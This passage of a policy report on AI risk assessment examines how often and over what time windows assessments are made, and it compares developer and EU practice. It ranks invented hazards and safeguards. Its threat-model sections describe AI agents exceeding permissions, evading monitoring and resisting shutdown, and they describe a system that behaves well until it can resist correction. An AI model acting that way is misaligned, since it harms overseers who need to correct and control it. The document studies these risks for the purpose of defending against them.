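If a hazard grows exponentially, an estimate becomes too low by a factor of 2^(t/d), where t is the time since the last assessment and d is the hazard's doubling time. Assessors who want to stay within a factor of two must reassess more often than the hazard doubles. For accidents caused by agents, growth by a factor of 2.5 to 5 a year means a doubling every five to nine months. An annual estimate would be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 5 by the end of the year, and a quarterly one by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 by the end of the quarter.

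Current practice roughly meets this standard. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use may pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Under the EU code, developers send the authorities an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. The code makes an exception for models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, even if their use has doubled. Another clause requires an update if changes in use undermine the case that the risk is acceptable, but the developer has to notice those changes. In July 2026 EU officials and developers discussed using data on real-world use for this purpose, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

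The rules change more slowly. Developers who follow the EU code review their safety frameworks every 12 months and consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12. Google DeepMind updates its framework at least once a year, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company has actually published a new version every seven to nine months, judging by the dates in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter suggested updating it about every two years. Over two years, at METR's estimated pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 48-fold.

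A fixed timetable for updating risk assessments is not enough when progress is uneven. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should also trigger an update. Anthropic also treats a doubling of the usual rate of progress as a threshold if automated research is a plausible cause. If a year of progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. A hazard that grew in step with capability would then double in half the time, so assessors would have to review it twice as often.

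Risk assessments need a long window even when they are reviewed often. Suppose officials update a two-year assessment every three months and it is always accurate. A danger that will arrive in 2033 first appears in their assessment in 2031. If the safeguard takes four years to build, it will be ready in 2035, two years too late, even with monthly reviews.

Nuclear regulators combine risk limits with periodic reviews. According to Behrens and Özcan, French operators must keep the annual chance of reactor failure below a limit, submit periodic safety reviews and renew their licences. A plant that only just met the US limit on core damage, a one in 10,000 chance per year, would have a 0.4% chance of core damage over 40 years. The regulator can consider the 40-year risk when it licenses the plant and still order changes later.

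Developers could take a longer view by publishing when they expect each safeguard to work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a step in this direction. It sets public goals for the coming months and years, although GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they are not hard commitments. Anthropic marked one goal, launching ambitious research projects on security, as complete in April 2026 after choosing two projects and starting work on them. But assessors need to know when the resulting protection will work, which could be years later.

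### Windows for five harms

The table applies these rules to five harms. Each harm should have figures for two, five and ten years so that readers can compare the harms. The last column lists the windows that matter most for decisions about each harm. The growth rates come from the evidence on capability, use and defences, while the lead times and windows are rough judgements.

| Harm | Growth | Lead time of safeguards | Reversibility | Main windows |
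|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeding their permissions | 2.5 to 5 times a year if the accident rate per use is constant | Weeks to months for tighter permissions and isolation | Usually reversible | 2 and 5 years |
| Cyber misuse | Higher since autumn 2026, growth rate unknown | Days to months for patches, 3 to 5 years to replace old control systems | Mostly reversible, apart from deaths | 2, 5 and 10 years |
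| Biological misuse | One-time rise of up to fivefold | Months for filters on models, 2 to 5 years for DNA screening laws and vaccine factories | Epidemics end, but deaths are permanent | 5 and 10 years |
| Sudden loss of control | Not measured | Months for containment, unknown for reliable ways to correct a misaligned model | Possibly irreversible | 2, 5, 10 and 30 years, and per new model |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Not measured, probably follows adoption | 5 to 15 years for laws and institutions | Harder to reverse each year | 10 and 30 years |

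The same harm can require two time horizons when some safeguards against it take longer to put in place than others. A hospital deciding how fast to install patches can use a horizon of two years or less. A power company that takes four years to replace its control systems and then keeps the new ones for six needs a ten-year horizon.

Cyber misuse is also the harm for which short windows are safest, because small incidents are likely to give some warning. Caputo and colleagues expect minor cyber harms before major ones, since attackers will exploit weak systems before well-defended ones. There is less reason to expect early warning from a capable system that resists correction, because it might behave well until it had a good chance of resisting successfully.

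Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and lists only the sudden kind among the risks that motivate developers' usual capability tests. In a gradual loss, people would hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take back control. No single event marks its beginning, so assessors have to choose a point to forecast, such as when a government could no longer run its tax system without AI.

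They also need a fixed starting point. Suppose that people's ability to reverse such decisions falls by 10% a year. An assessor who makes a new two-year forecast every two years, each time starting from the present, will always report an expected loss of 19%, even though people will have lost 65% of their original ability after ten years.

OpenAI's rules could also exclude a gradual loss of influence. According to The Decoder, the company tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A gradual loss might count as irreversible, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

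### Ranking three invented hazards

The first hazard in this exercise is an accident that kills 1,000 people and occurs at a constant rate of 4% a year. The second is an attack that kills 1,500 people and occurs at a rate that starts at 0.5% a year and doubles every two years. The third is a disaster that would kill 100,000 people and has a constant rate of 0.2% a year. All three can recur.

| Hazard | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
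|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 7.7% chance, 80 expected deaths | 18% chance, 200 expected deaths | 33% chance, 400 expected deaths |
| Attacks | 1.4% chance, 22 expected deaths | 6.5% chance, 101 expected deaths | 36% chance, 671 expected deaths |
| Disaster | 0.4% chance, 400 expected deaths | 1.0% chance, 1,000 expected deaths | 2.0% chance, 2,000 expected deaths |

In every window, the disaster is the least likely hazard but has the most expected deaths, so assessors can report both conclusions without agreeing on how far ahead to look. The disaster keeps its lead in expected deaths unless assessors have overestimated its rate fivefold for windows of two or five years, or threefold for ten years. The order of the accidents and the attacks does depend on the window, because the attacks overtake the accidents on both measures somewhere between five and ten years.

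A ranking of safeguards may differ from a ranking of harms, however. Suppose each of the three hazards has a safeguard that would halve it, and all three safeguards cost the same. The next table gives the expected number of deaths each safeguard would prevent if work started today.

| Safeguard against | Lead time | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 6 months | 30 | 90 | 190 |
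| Attacks | 4 years | 0 | 18 | 303 |
| Disaster | 6 years | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The order over ten years is the reverse of the order over five. An assessor using a five-year window would correctly identify the disaster as the worst of the three hazards but find no reason to build the safeguard against it.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that when different models rank safeguards in the same order, decision-makers can have more confidence in that order even if the numbers differ. This is reasonable if the models are different enough. But ten models that all stop at five years would all put the accidents first because they share that time horizon.

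### Would longer windows hide urgent harms?

A long window can make a present danger look small next to a speculative one. Delaying the safeguard against attacks by a year would lead to about 18 expected deaths, and delaying the one against accidents would lead to about 20, so neither is clearly more urgent, even though the first looks much better over ten years. The same delay to the safeguard against the disaster would lead to 100. Publishing the expected deaths from a year's delay beside each long-range total would keep readers from overlooking urgent harms.

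This does not fully answer the objection, because a government can still direct its budget toward whichever harm has the most frightening ten-year figure. It can reduce that danger by budgeting separately for emergency response and long-term safeguards, so that the people who patch hospital computers do not have to compete for money with those who study loss of control.

### False precision and cost

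Giving a hazard rate for each of ten years implies far more precision than anyone's knowledge of AI supports. Caputo and colleagues accept that estimates for some AI risks have "unacceptably large error bars" and recommend using scenarios for those risks instead. Jackson and colleagues warn that a very detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. This objection to yearly rates is strongest for loss of control, where an assessor might be unsure whether the rate is 0.01% or 1% a year.

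An assessor in that position can give the range and report only the conclusions that hold across it. If even the range seems baseless, the assessor could still include time in scenarios by describing a series of stages, in which AI systems first exceed their permissions, then evade monitoring, then resist shutdown, and judging which stage the systems could plausibly reach within two, five or ten years. This is enough to show whether a safeguard with a six-year lead time might come too late.

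Estimates built from scenarios are probably too low. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that many current methods give only a minimum for the total risk, because nobody can list every way a disaster could happen. The underestimate is likely to grow with a longer time horizon, since more unforeseen capabilities and uses can appear in ten years than in two. A ten-year scenario-based estimate can help people choose between safeguards, but they should not conclude from a low figure that a system is safe.

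Workshop participants also feared that people who model AI risks and test AI systems already have too few resources to keep up. Once an assessor has yearly rates, adding more windows takes only simple arithmetic. Gathering evidence and consulting experts take far more time and money, so assessors should concentrate on the harms and safeguards whose rank changes with the window. In the invented example, a more exact death toll for the disaster would be a poor use of money, but better evidence on how fast the attacks are growing could change the order of the safeguards.
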